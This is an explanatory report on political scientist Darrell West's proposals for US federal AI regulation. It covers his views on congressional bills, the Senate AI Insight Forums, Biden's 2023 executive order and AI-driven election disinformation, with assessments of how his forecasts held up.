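# Darrell West on US federal AI regulation and executive action

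## What does Darrell West want federal AI regulation to do?

Darrell M. West is an American political scientist who studies how governments use and regulate technology. He is a senior fellow in the Center for Technology Innovation at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and was previously vice president and director of its Governance Studies programme, according to his Brookings profile. Before that he taught for 26 years at Brown University, where he directed the Taubman Center for Public Policy from 2000 to 2008. His *Digital Government* (2005), a study of technology and the performance of public agencies, won the American Political Science Association's award for the best book on technology. He is co-editor-in-chief of TechTank, the Brookings technology blog, and co-hosts the podcast of the same name. He writes about many subjects besides artificial intelligence. His list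 *Brookings Reports by Darrell M. West* runs from mobile phones and medicine in 2009 to data centres in January 2026, and includes immigration, the Electoral College and Mars.

The federal government has several tools for regulating AI, which differ mainly in whom they can compel. A statute is a law passed by Congress that can bind private companies and lasts until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, a later president can revoke it, and it reaches private firms only where the president or an agency already has legal power over them. Agency guidance explains how an agency interprets the law or what it advises. Firms often follow guidance because it is a good indication of how the agency will act, but ignoring it is not in itself an offence. Procurement, or government purchasing,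 works through contract terms, which bind only firms that choose to sell to the government. In *Reforming federal procurement and acquisitions policies* (2023), West put federal purchases from outside contractors at around $665 billion a year, a tenth of the budget.

West usually names a problem and who should address it, but he often doesn't specify the policy instrument, so it is unclear whether several of his proposals would be binding or voluntary.

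### *Turning Point* and the 2020 proposals

West and Allen (2020) set out the fullest version of the programme in *Turning Point*. John R. Allen, a retired Marine general, was then president of Brookings. They argue that public policy will decide whether AI turns out well or badly. In *Will artificial intelligence lead to utopia or dystopia?* (2020), a Brookings podcast about the book, West said that people deal with the harms of any technology "through laws, policies and regulations". Answering questions on Reddit that year, he called Elon Musk's warnings about AI overblown and said he worried more about bias, lack of transparency, human safety and basic fairness. Much of the programme therefore concerns software that makes judgments about people.

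West and Allen want some rules that apply to every industry, which they call horizontal, and others for single sectors, which they call vertical. West told the interviewer Andy Fitch that privacy probably calls for a general rule, since many kinds of business raise the same issues and a weakness in one sector exposes the others. He said self-driving cars need consistent rules across the 50 states because a manufacturer cannot build one model for Montana and another for Illinois. For other issues, he would limit each rule to the specific problem, saying, "You really need to match the problems and the regulatory action." When a Reddit user asked whether the country needed a federal agency with the power to halt dangerous systems, West replied that many agencies already share oversight by sector and that some of it should stay with them.

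According to a Cato Institute review, the book also recommends advisory boards at federal agencies, independent audits for bias, a reconsideration of digital platforms' legal immunity, insurance against AI risks, and penalties for malicious use. Companies would hire ethicists, set up internal review boards, and annotate their code so that outsiders could later reconstruct why the developers made a given choice.

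West highlighted a handful of his proposals at a launch event on 10 August 2020, transcribed in Brookings' *Why the World Is at a Turning Point with Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The most distinctive is the AI impact statement. West took the idea from the environmental impact statement, which the United States had adopted 50 years earlier so that someone would study a project's effects before it went ahead. He would apply it to publicly funded AI that affects very large numbers of people. The organisation responsible would consider the social and ethical consequences and say how it might reduce them.

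Accounts of the event differ on how binding the AI statements would be. West said that organisations "should" produce them. In Brookings' recap, agencies would "consider" the statements and companies "could" use them. Katie Malone, who covered the event for the trade publication MeriTalk, described a requirement. The environmental comparison supports Malone's reading, since federal law makes those statements compulsory for major federal projects. But that law only requires an agency to study and disclose the harm, and the agency can still go ahead. An AI statement on the same model would work the same way. It might not need a new statute, because the government is paying and a president could order agencies to write the condition into their contracts, though the next president could remove it.

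West's second proposal for Washington was to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress technical analysis until the Republican majority under Speaker Newt Gingrich closed it in 1995. Legislators lost their adviser just as the internet was taking off, a decision West described to Fitch as "stunningly poor judgment". He also argued for the office's return in a separate brief, *It is time to restore the US Office of Technology Assessment*. Congress would have to restore the office, which would then do research, compare policy options and give sustained attention to the social effects of AI. It would have no power over companies, and its value would depend on whether members used its work. West also told Fitch that since 1995 the country had lacked "any clear federal contribution" to the debate over digital technology. That is a little too strong, because the Government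 Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, has set up its own technology assessment team. The Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* considers three options (strengthening that team, reviving the old office with new procedures, or doing both) and prefers the last.

West's third proposal is to apply the discrimination rules that govern shops, landlords and employers online as well. He and Allen had already pointed to a Harvard Business School study of Airbnb, which found that hosts accepted people with recognisably Black names about 16 percent less often than people with recognisably white ones. Congress would extend the statutes where they fall short, and agencies would enforce them. On Reddit he added that an AI system that discriminates should face the same penalty as a human. Unlike an impact statement, this proposal could rely on the courts and remedies that already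 exist under discrimination law.

### Broad objectives over particular algorithms

Two years before the book, West and Allen (2018), in *How artificial intelligence is transforming the world*, had made nine recommendations:

- improve researchers' access to data
- increase government investment in AI
- promote digital education and workforce development
- create a federal AI advisory committee
- engage with state and local officials
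- regulate broad objectives more than specific algorithms
- take bias seriously
- maintain mechanisms for human oversight and control
- penalise malicious behaviour and promote cybersecurity

Several items on the list would help the industry grow, and the list as a whole is more favorable to developers than the word "regulation" suggests. According to a disclosure in the Brookings essay, Amazon provided support for the publication. The essay also includes Brookings's usual statement that the conclusions are the authors' own.

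The sixth item shows most clearly how West thinks regulation should work. He and Allen argued that governments should decide what they want from AI and pass policies that advance it, rather than try to open the "black boxes" to see how each algorithm operates. They wrote that rules for individual algorithms would limit innovation and make AI hard for companies to use. For example, they expected Europe's data protection rules to hold back self-driving cars by restricting the collection of location data. New York City had just faced a similar choice. A bill there would originally have made companies publish the source code of algorithms that city agencies used, but after criticism its sponsor settled for a task force to study the matter.

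This does not obviously fit with the 2020 proposals for annotated code and outside audits, or with the two men's call in the same 2018 essay for more transparency in how AI systems operate. The positions can be reconciled if the developer keeps the record, an independent auditor examines the results and the government holds the company to a general standard such as non-discrimination. West seems to have roughly this in mind, though he does not spell it out.

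West's March 2022 Brookings report, *Six Steps to Responsible AI in the Federal Government*, covers the government's own use of AI. He argues that nearly everyone endorses fairness, transparency and safety, but few can say how to put them into practice. He recommends concrete codes of conduct; operational tools that promote ethical principles and fight bias; clear evaluation benchmarks and metrics; technical standards for common problems; pilot projects and "sandboxes", where staff can test software without exposing many people to it; and a workforce with both technical and nontechnical skills.

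Agencies could do nearly all of this without new legislation, and none of it would directly bind a company that does no government work. West discusses procurement as a way to help officials choose suitable products, and does not suggest there that agencies use contract terms to set standards for the industry.

West is more candid about difficulties in the report than in the earlier lists. He thinks the statistician Richard Berk and colleagues are probably right that no algorithm can satisfy every kind of fairness at once, or maximise fairness and accuracy together. He wants technical standards to catch proxies, which are innocuous-looking data that stand in for race or sex in a loan decision. He and Allen recommended human oversight in 2018, but he now cites the University of Michigan scholar Ben Green, who doubts that people are much good at supervising algorithms. West concludes that manual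 checks could make bias worse unless reviewers get better at overcoming their own biases.

### An impact statement for a benefits system

Suppose a federal agency pays a company to build software that scores claims for a benefit with several million recipients. Low-risk claims go straight to payment, and high-risk ones go to an investigator. West has never worked through an impact statement for such a system, but his *Using AI and machine learning to reduce government fraud* (2021) covers a closely related subject and supplies some of the missing detail.

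1. *Does the system need a statement?* West specifies the test: public finance, and an effect on large numbers, "like millions of people". This system passes. He leaves the exact threshold open, and with it the case of a state agency that buys a similar tool partly with federal money.

2. *Who writes it?* West said "organizations", and the Brookings recap assigns the task to the private developer. Whether the agency must write or check a statement of its own is open. It ought to matter, since the developer has a contract to lose.

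3. *What does it cover?* West specifies social and ethical consequences. Here those would include honest claimants who wait for money or never get it, and the privacy of people whose records the agency combines. The fraud report describes a Dutch system that checked claimants' finances until a district court ruled it illegal for failing to "strike a fair balance" between private life and fraud prevention. West leaves open what evidence a statement must contain.

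4. *How does anyone measure unfairness?* The fraud report suggests a yardstick, though West does not tie it to impact statements: the four-fifths rule, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses for hiring. If the software clears 90 of every 100 claims from one group and 63 from another, the ratio is 0.7. That is below 0.8, so West would flag the software for further analysis. He leaves open which rate to compare. Take a system that clears 95 and 90 claims in 100. The ratio is about 0.95, a comfortable pass, yet the second group faces investigation twice as often as the first (10 claims in 100 against 5).

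5. *What happens about the harms?* West specifies that the organisation should say how it might mitigate them. His reports offer some candidates, such as a small pilot before the full launch and human investigators for the doubtful cases. Whether anyone has to carry the measures out is open.

6. *Who approves the system?* West proposes internal review boards for agencies, like the university committees that vet research on human subjects. In the 2022 report he also mentions reviews before purchase, public disclosure, comment periods and a chance to raise due process challenges. He presents these as stages agencies typically go through, although the paper he cites for them, by Dillon Reisman and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, is a proposed framework. He does not say whether a board could refuse a system, or how its work would relate to the statement.

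7. *What happens after launch?* West wants continuing evaluation of how the system affects different groups, and he endorses Reisman's call for researchers and auditors to examine systems already in use. He leaves open who would suspend a system that did badly, and whether a claimant could sue over a careless statement or a missing one.

The statement would therefore do little for someone whose claim the software wrongly delayed. Enforcing existing discrimination law, as West proposes, would probably help them more, at least if the error was linked to race, sex or another protected characteristic.

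### Cost, delay and paperwork

The environmental model also provides the most obvious argument against the idea. Environmental reviews have a reputation for being long and slow, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has urged the government to exempt AI data centres and their power sources from them. That dispute is about construction, but the same worry applies to software. An agency with a backlog of claims might wait months for a document, and a large contractor might learn to produce good documents without changing its product. The Cato review similarly questioned whether the book's ethical safeguards for companies would have more than "advisory" weight with executives.

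West has himself complained about slow government. In 2018 he and Allen supported a bill to create a federal AI advisory committee, but they wanted the committee to report in 180 days rather than the bill's 540 because they thought the longer wait would mean missed opportunities. The fraud report criticises federal purchasing for its long sequence of analyses, bids and appeals. An impact statement would add another step to that sequence, and West does not say how long it should take.

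West's closest reply is general and does not help an agency waiting for a review. At the 2020 event, he said that clearer rules would improve the country's ability to innovate and that government inaction would slow it down. When an audience member asked about the tension between regulation and competition, he took the question to be about foreign rivals, agreed that this was "something that we have to worry about", and pointed to international agreements like those on chemical weapons.

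West offers a better answer in the fraud report, where he warns that launching new software on millions of people at once is almost never wise, because there will always be defects. A pilot could supply the evidence for the impact statement while the agency was still testing, so the review need not add much time, and the threshold of millions would exempt small projects. This addresses the problem of delay better than the problem of empty paperwork. Robles and Mallinson, who reviewed *Turning Point* for the journal *Science & Technology Studies*, found its regulatory recommendations specific but limited in depth, and noted that it calls for a balance between innovation and regulation without prescribing how to strike one. The impact statement is a fair example, since it has no deadline and nobody has clear authority to reject a bad one.

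## How has West judged Congress's AI bills and the Senate AI Insight Forums?

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 led Congress to take up AI in earnest in 2023. West's main published response was a Brookings commentary on a single Senate hearing. There is no known assessment by him of the AI Insight Forums or of any particular bill from 2023 or 2024. The closest is a podcast episode he co-hosted about the document that came out of the forums.

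### The May 2023 hearing

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, testified before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law. Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, also testified. The chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recording in which voice-cloning software imitated him reading remarks written by ChatGPT. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) includes the remarks.

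West reviewed the hearing the next day in *Senate hearing highlights AI harms and need for tougher regulation* (2023). Senators and witnesses broadly agreed that AI could spread disinformation, bias decisions, invade privacy and eliminate jobs. West was more surprised that members of both parties wanted tougher regulation, and that nearly everyone, including the industry witnesses, wanted companies to disclose their use of AI.

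Much of the commentary reports other people's ideas. Montgomery wanted stricter rules for riskier uses and described IBM's internal ethics board, which resembles the review boards West and Allen recommended to companies in 2020. Marcus liked the idea of labels similar to those on food. Several senators thought the government might license high-risk systems, as long as the rules did not restrict open-source models or small businesses. West compared this to driving or hunting licences, but did not say whether he supported it.

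West said that people need to know whether a human or an algorithm made what they are looking at. He also wanted third parties to test large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and publish the results. *Turning Point* had already called for independent audits for bias, and this proposal extended that idea to a new kind of product.

His view of a new regulator had changed more. In 2020 he wanted existing agencies to keep some of the oversight, but now he wrote that "it may be time to develop a new agency" with the expertise to monitor, assess and regulate AI. Without one, he expected separate rules for finance, health, transport, education, housing and employment, a "Tower of Babel" he thought would be disorganised and ineffective.

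West did not explain the change. A plausible reason is that a general-purpose chatbot does not belong to any one sector. His two precedents, the highway safety regulator that followed the car and the Federal Communications Commission that followed radio and television, are imperfect because each agency deals mainly with one industry. An AI agency would overlap with bank supervisors, medical regulators and many others. West did not say which regulator would prevail in a dispute, or whether the new agency could issue licences or fines.

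Some of his Brookings colleagues had different priorities. The following week Nicol Turner Lee, who directs the Center for Technology Innovation and co-hosts TechTank with West, joined three other scholars in *What should the regulation of generative AI look like?* (2023). Turner Lee thought Congress could make quick progress by requiring companies to tell consumers about AI-generated content. Mark MacCarthy first asked for money so that existing agencies could hire technical staff and enforce existing law. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warned against simply copying the older agencies, which he thought were too slow and too prone to micromanage. He preferred to have companies and civil society draft standards with an agency, which would then approve and enforce them. West's proposal was too brief to address MacCarthy's or Wheeler's points.

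The agreement West noticed in 2023 was mostly about the problems, and some of it did not last. When Altman next testified before Congress, on 8 May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered rules must not slow American AI. Fortune (2025) described his audience as largely friendly and deferential.

### Bills close to West's proposals

West's commentary on the hearing does not name a bill, but several proposals from the following months resembled things he had asked for.

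The AI Labeling Act, which Senators Brian Schatz and John Kennedy introduced in October 2023, would have made developers attach "clear and conspicuous" notices to AI-generated content, according to Turner Lee and Malamud's *How Congress can secure Biden's AI legacy* (2024). That is close to the disclosure West favoured. In September 2023, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, announced a framework that included a counterpart to West's proposed agency. Covington's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023) describes the framework as a licensing approach. It called for an independent oversight body to license developers of advanced models, which is more definite than anything West had written.

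The National AI Commission Act, introduced in June 2023 by Representative Ted Lieu and others, would have set up a bipartisan commission to recommend how to regulate AI. It resembles the advisory committee that West and Allen had wanted in 2018, which Congress had already created in a defence act for the 2021 fiscal year. IDDP (2023), a research institute at George Washington University, listed the 118th Congress's AI bills and noted that some of the proposed task forces and reports overlapped with work required by earlier defence acts. It advised members not to ask underfunded agencies to do the same work twice.

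Turner Lee and Malamud thought the commission "could be a good place to start". Turner Lee also interviewed the bill's sponsor for TechTank (Turner Lee and Lieu, 2023, *California Congressman Ted Lieu talks about the state of AI governance*). West did not co-write the article or host the interview, so neither is evidence of what he thought of the bill.

None of these proposals became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. Turner Lee and Malamud wrote in January 2024 that Congress had yet to pass any legislation on AI. This is too strong, given the defence acts, but it is fair if limited to general rules for private AI companies.

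### How the forums worked

Senator Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, announced the forums in a speech in June 2023. Axios (2023) reported that he called ordinary hearings too slow and the wrong format for AI, but said committee chairs would still have to propose the legislation. In a hearing, senators take turns questioning witnesses in public, usually for a few minutes each, whereas in the forums they moderated while experts talked to one another in private. The Senate AI Working Group, made up of Schumer, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, later said it wanted an "unvarnished discussion" among people who seldom met.

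The nine sessions ran from 13 September to 6 December 2023. The first was introductory, and the other eight covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, AI risks, and national security. Michigan Public (2024) reported a total of more than 150 experts.

More than 60 senators attended the first forum, along with Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the heads of Google and Microsoft, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023). Unions and civil rights groups also took part. Later sessions were smaller and more specialised. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, reconstructed what happened from participants' accounts and written statements.

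Much of the argument at the seventh forum, which Turner Lee attended, was about the NO FAKES Act, a draft bill to stop people from making digital replicas of performers without permission. The actors' union endorsed the bill's protections. The Motion Picture Association wanted stronger safeguards for free speech before it would support the bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn was one of the sponsors. West had reported in May on her complaint about an AI song in the style of Garth Brooks.

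Schumer began the eighth forum by giving each of the 17 participants up to 30 seconds to estimate the chances that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) would end in disaster or turn out well. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Miller that the people who put the risk of disaster at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest.

### The Senate AI roadmap and the TechTank episode

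The four senators published their 31-page roadmap on 15 May 2024. Its most concrete proposal was to spend $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence, a level an earlier national commission had recommended. Consumer Finance Monitor (2024) correctly gives this as an annual figure to be reached "as soon as possible", while *Chuck Schumer's light-touch plan for AI* (GZERO Media, 2024) spreads the same sum over three years. The senators also backed a national privacy law and asked committees to consider job losses, deepfakes, long-term risks and the enforcement of existing law against AI systems.

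Some of the senators' proposals match what West had been recommending since 2018, particularly research funding, workforce training and a general privacy rule. The senators did not propose the new agency he had suggested a year earlier.

West and Turner Lee discussed the roadmap on TechTank on 28 May 2024, without an outside guest. Brookings' unsigned summary of the episode, *What to make of the new AI Roadmap* (2024), called the plan "ambitious" and mentioned criticism that it favoured industry and offered too little protection against harm. The summary quotes neither host, so the criticism cannot be attributed to West, and his presenting the episode with Turner Lee does not mean he shared her opinions. The critic named West in press coverage of the roadmap is Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, not Darrell West.

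### Critics, supporters and the legislative record

Critics objected to both the forums' secrecy and their guest list. Before the first session, Lazzaro (2023) objected in *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I* that the Senate had limited who could join the conversation. Miller counted 13 union representatives among the 127 people who attended the first seven forums. The national security session was even less balanced, with two civil liberties groups and one union among 21 participants, most of whom came from technology or defence companies.

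Many of the same critics disliked the resulting roadmap. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had helped write the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Tech Policy Press in 2024 that the process had been "skewed and overbalanced" and that the roadmap was a disappointment. Sarah Myers West and her colleague Amba Kak said that a long list of proposals was "no substitute for enforceable law".

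Supporters thought senators should learn about the technology before writing rules for it. CEPA, a think tank, reported in *Congress talks AI with tech titans* (2023) that all the American and European experts it consulted found the listening sessions useful. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) reports that the senators had also received private briefings, including the first classified one on AI for the whole Senate. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group whose president spoke at the privacy forum, credited the sessions with educating policymakers but worried about the balance of any legislation that followed. The Bipartisan Policy Center was happier with the outcome and praised the roadmap for carefully weighing AI's benefits against its dangers.

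West's campaign to revive the Office of Technology Assessment suggests that he would accept the supporters' premise. But that office had a permanent staff who published studies year after year, whereas the forums were private and lasted three months. Fewer senators may also have learned from the forums than the first day's attendance implied. Miller's lists show only two senators besides the hosts at the session on AI risks and five at the one on national security.

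It is also doubtful that ignorance was the main obstacle. By October 2023, congressional committees had held nearly three dozen hearings on AI that year, and members had put forward more than 30 bills, according to Inside Global Tech (2023). *Welcome to Session 2 of the 118th US Congress* (2024), a review of the year in Tech Policy Press, criticized lawmakers for having "started from scratch" although they already had dozens of relevant proposals.

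Congress's legislative record weakens the supporters' case. In autumn 2023 Schumer expected to draft legislation within a few months. After the last forums Rounds said the group was looking at "five or six" bills but would not name them, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). In its roadmap, the group then left the drafting to the committees. When critics objected to the lack of specific bills, Schumer replied that the roadmap was only ever meant to inform those committees, Lawfare reported in 2024. Congress did pass a narrow law in 2025 against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. But The Center Square reported in 2026 that no general AI framework had got out of committee in either chamber. In October of that year, Baird (2026) still described Congress as "unprepared" in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk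 is Overdue*.

The outcome fits the critics' view better, because companies avoided the binding rules that the critics wanted, but this doesn't show that the closed format was to blame. Congress also never appropriated the $32 billion a year, which is odd if industry had captured the process. It had also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, despite support in both parties. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) attributes that failure to disputes over legal liability and over how far federal law should displace state law, and predicts that the same disputes will delay broad AI bills. If that is right, public sessions with a better guest list would probably have improved the roadmap but not led Congress to pass a law.

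## Why did West say Biden's 2023 order did not go far enough, and was he right?

On 30 October 2023, while the Insight Forums were still running, President Biden signed the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence. West welcomed the order but thought it did too little about disinformation, false content that people spread to mislead. He was right about that. His forecast that disinformation would flood the 2024 elections was only partly right, and the law he wanted from Congress would have done little against the foreign governments he feared.

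### What the order contained

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) sets out eight principles. AI should be safe and secure, and the government should promote innovation and competition, support workers, advance civil rights, protect consumers, protect privacy, manage its own use of AI responsibly and lead internationally. Most of the text is instructions to agencies, usually with deadlines. The National Science Foundation, for example, had 90 days to start a pilot programme giving researchers access to computing power and data. The Department of Energy had 270 days to plan tools for testing whether AI models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats.

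Few of these instructions placed new duties on private companies. The main exception relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute that lets the president impose requirements on industry for national defence. The Commerce Department had 90 days to make developers of the most powerful models report their training plans, how they protected the models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and their safety test results. Until Commerce chose another threshold, the rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The rule was meant for systems that might help people build weapons, attack computer networks or evade human control. A cheap voice-cloning program could deceive many voters and still probably fall far below the threshold.

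The order's first paragraph lists disinformation among AI's possible harms, but the order set slow deadlines for addressing it. Commerce had 240 days to report on ways to trace, label and detect AI-generated content, and another 180 to turn the report into guidance. The White House budget office then had 180 more to tell agencies how to label and authenticate their own publications. The last deadline therefore fell in June 2025, seven months after the 2024 election. President Trump had revoked the order by then (Federal Register, 2025).

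### West's response

West was one of 14 scholars who commented in Brookings' *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises?* He applauded the order and called it "long overdue", since algorithms were already used in schools, hospitals, transport and defence. He was the only contributor whose main complaint was disinformation. "I expect a tsunami of disinformation in the 2024 elections," he wrote, and he thought the order would do little to stem it.

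He gave several reasons. A close, high-stakes race would tempt people to win at any cost, and some technically capable foreign governments already had a preferred winner. New AI tools made convincing fakes easy to produce, and false videos had just spread quickly during the war between Israel and Hamas. But some of the videos he described were old or came from other regions, and people had only given them new captions, which doesn't require generative AI.

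West had made a similar forecast earlier in 2023, after the Republican National Committee released an AI-generated video attacking Biden. He predicted in Brookings' *How AI will transform the 2024 elections* that anyone would be able to produce political fakes without technical skill and that campaigns would answer each other within minutes. West praised the committee for voluntarily disclosing its use of AI but doubted that others would follow. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni was also alarmed and predicted a "tsunami of misinformation", according to Fortune (2023).

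West criticized the order because its watermarking provisions could not reach content from outside the government or from abroad without new legislation. Watermarking means marking digital content so that people can check its origin, or check that AI made it. If agencies mark their own videos, viewers can confirm that a government announcement is genuine. But viewers can't use the mark to identify a forged video of a candidate, because the candidate's real videos don't carry a government mark either.

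West therefore asked Congress to require campaigns to disclose AI-generated content in their communications, and to make sure AI systems were safe and trustworthy. He also wanted legislators to extend the order's rules to private and foreign entities, and argued that the government could use its purchasing power to develop standards and best practices. He didn't say what penalty a campaign would face or how Congress would enforce a rule against a foreign entity.

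### Where his colleagues agreed

Mark MacCarthy raised a similar objection to West's. He thought the order relied too much on voluntary measures outside national security, such as watermarking standards that Commerce would develop but private companies could ignore. But MacCarthy praised Biden for not setting up a new AI agency, while West had suggested one only five months earlier. West did not repeat the suggestion in his response.

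Tom Wheeler also called for legislation, both to widen the order's reach and to make its protections last. He thought the president had gone about as far as existing law allowed, and that a successor could overturn the order "with the stroke of a pen". A successor did so within 15 months. West wanted Congress to widen the order's reach, but he doesn't mention this risk in his short contribution.

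John Villasenor, by contrast, thought the order went too far by stretching the Defense Production Act well beyond the law's original purpose, though he liked the order's measures to train and recruit AI specialists. He also worried that a government list of who held powerful models and large computing clusters would be valuable to foreign spies. West did not comment on the Act. The kind of new statute West wanted could have answered Villasenor's complaint about legal authority, but the list would have been just as valuable to spies.

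### The forecast and the 2024 election

There was a lot of disinformation in 2024, and some of it came from abroad. The Hill's *Disinformation from adversaries and Americans swamped 2024 election* described a new high for foreign influence efforts. Nelson and West (2024) listed several in *Foreign influence operations in the 2024 elections*. American officials had accused the Russian broadcaster RT of using AI and automated accounts to spread propaganda videos. A Chinese operation posed as American voters on TikTok and X, and some of its videos had up to 1.5 million views. Iranian hackers broke into the email of Roger Stone, a Republican consultant, although that required no fake content.

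The evidence that AI was behind much of the disinformation is weaker. *What role is AI playing in election disinformation?*, a June 2024 Brookings podcast with West's colleague Valerie Wirtschafter, reported limited evidence that AI tools were widely used. In October, the Atlantic Council (2024) found that few deepfakes (realistic AI-made imitations of real people) had the impact observers feared, and that people treated most of them more like memes than evidence. *Has the AI Election Threat Materialized?*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, likewise reported no "deluge of deepfakes" in the weeks before the vote.

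In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published after the election, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024) examined every case in *Wired* magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world. They judged the purpose of each use and what similar content would have cost without AI. In 39 of the 78 cases they found no intent to deceive. Some of these were campaigns translating speeches or politicians using AI versions of their own voices. Most of the deceptive content would have been cheap to produce without AI.

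Spending on AI-generated ads was also trivial for a presidential election. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, put the value of such ads in the 2024 cycle at $50,000, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). This only partly tests West's forecast, because he expected many of the fakes to spread as ordinary social media posts. All these counts also exclude anything undetected, and the Atlantic Council thought some foreign operations had almost certainly not yet been found.

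Preparation may have helped as well. A specialist quoted in Axios' *Measuring disinformation in elections is becoming outdated* (2024) called foreign disinformation around election day "a nothing burger", but added that this sometimes happens because people have acted in advance. If so, warnings like West's could have helped prevent the harm they predicted. That explanation is hard to test because it would fit almost any quiet election.

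West kept to his forecast throughout the campaign. In August he said in CNN's *AI, Disinformation, and the 2024 Election* (2024) that the country was seeing "disinformation on steroids". Two days after the vote, in Brookings' *How disinformation defined the 2024 election narrative* (2024), he argued that false claims had shaped how voters saw the candidates, immigration, crime and the economy. He acknowledged that inflation, border security and cultural issues had also contributed to Trump's victory.

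His evidence is mostly that voters' views were gloomier than official statistics. False claims could explain some of the difference, but so could party loyalty or anger at prices that stayed high after inflation slowed. Many of his examples also had little to do with AI. The story that immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating cats and dogs began as a rumour. A Russian video about illegal voting in Georgia used a man posing as a Haitian immigrant. The fake picture of Kamala Harris embracing the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which West mentioned in almost every interview, fits his forecast better, but he gives no evidence that it changed anyone's vote.

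West had been more cautious a month earlier. Asked in Brookings' *How do artificial intelligence and disinformation impact elections?* (2024) how a social scientist could determine the effect of disinformation, he said researchers lacked the data and instruments to be definitive. He particularly worried about the Electoral College, because a fake might need to sway only a few people in the right states. That autumn he spoke of a margin of perhaps 20,000 votes in a handful of states. Trump won Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania by about 230,000 votes combined, and Harris needed all three to win. Roughly 115,000 people would have had to switch sides, so it is unlikely, though not impossible, that fakes decided the result.

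### *Lies that Kill*

West's book from that year with Elaine Kamarck, a Brookings scholar of American politics, helps to explain why AI mattered less than he had expected. In *Lies that Kill*, Kamarck and West (2024) argue that disinformation thrives on political hostility, cheap technology, organised networks and profit. The book opens with Pizzagate, a 2016 conspiracy theory that began when users of an internet forum decided that "cheese pizza" in a Clinton adviser's leaked emails was code for child pornography. A man later took a gun to a Washington pizzeria to look for the supposed victims. The leak and the rumour both came years before the current AI tools.

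At the book's launch, transcribed in Brookings' *Strategies for People to Protect Themselves from Disinformation* (2024), West said he was most surprised by how profitable disinformation is. Websites earn money from subscriptions, advertising and merchandise. His historical example was the Ku Klux Klan, which raised $25 million in 1924, equivalent to more than $300 million today, partly by requiring its members to buy official robes. If people already want to believe the worst of their opponents, and others can make money by supplying disinformation, then crude lies will often be enough, and better tools may add less than one would expect.

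This makes AI disclosure rules look less important, and West and Kamarck hardly mentioned them at the book's launch. Kamarck, who presented most of the remedies, wanted to make disinformation less profitable, require social media companies to register users' real names and have election officials publish accurate information. She also said there was little need for laws specific to AI, because existing laws forbid much of the harm. West agreed that libel, defamation and consumer fraud laws could apply. "We have the laws to do it," he said, but prosecutors lacked the staff and skills to investigate digital crime.

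The best-known American election deepfake of 2024 supports their point. Before the New Hampshire primary, voters received automated calls that imitated Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant responsible $6 million under existing rules against disguising the source of a call. But a state jury later acquitted him of criminal charges, so existing law did not fully address the problem.

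### AI persuasion since 2024

West's warning seems more justified two years later. The Wesleyan Media Project had identified 220 AI-generated ads by October 2026, worth more than $137 million, according to Xinhua. The project considered that figure "almost certainly" too low because AI is hard to detect. Not all the ads were deceptive, but many carried no disclosure.

Experiments also suggest that conversation with AI can change political opinions. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans discuss the presidential race with a chatbot randomly assigned to support one of the candidates, about two months before the 2024 election. A chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The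 participants had agreed to the conversation, whereas a real campaign would first have to get voters to start one. But they knew they were talking to an AI and it still persuaded some of them, which suggests that disclosure may not be enough to protect voters.

West had already seen this difficulty by March 2024, when he moderated a Brookings discussion of AI and elections. Government Technology's *How Can Government Fight Back Against Disinformation?* quotes him as saying that a warning "does not necessarily protect us from the potential harm of manipulation". He had asked Congress to require such warnings less than five months earlier. His articles in September and November 2024 concentrated on content moderation, public education and the profits from disinformation, and did not call for AI disclosure.

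### Disclosure rules in Congress and the courts

Congress considered the kind of law West wanted. The AI Transparency in Elections Act, from Senators Amy Klobuchar and Lisa Murkowski, would have required a disclaimer on political ads that AI had substantially created or altered. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would have banned some deceptive fakes of federal candidates. The Senate Rules Committee approved both on 15 May 2024, the day the Senate AI roadmap came out, but neither received a full Senate vote before that Congress ended.

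West was too optimistic about federal legislation. In October 2024 he told the Brookings podcast that it was likely "in the very near future", because both parties feared their opponents would use AI against them. He had given almost a dozen briefings on Capitol Hill over the previous year. He also expected technology companies to ask for a national law once enough states had passed different laws.

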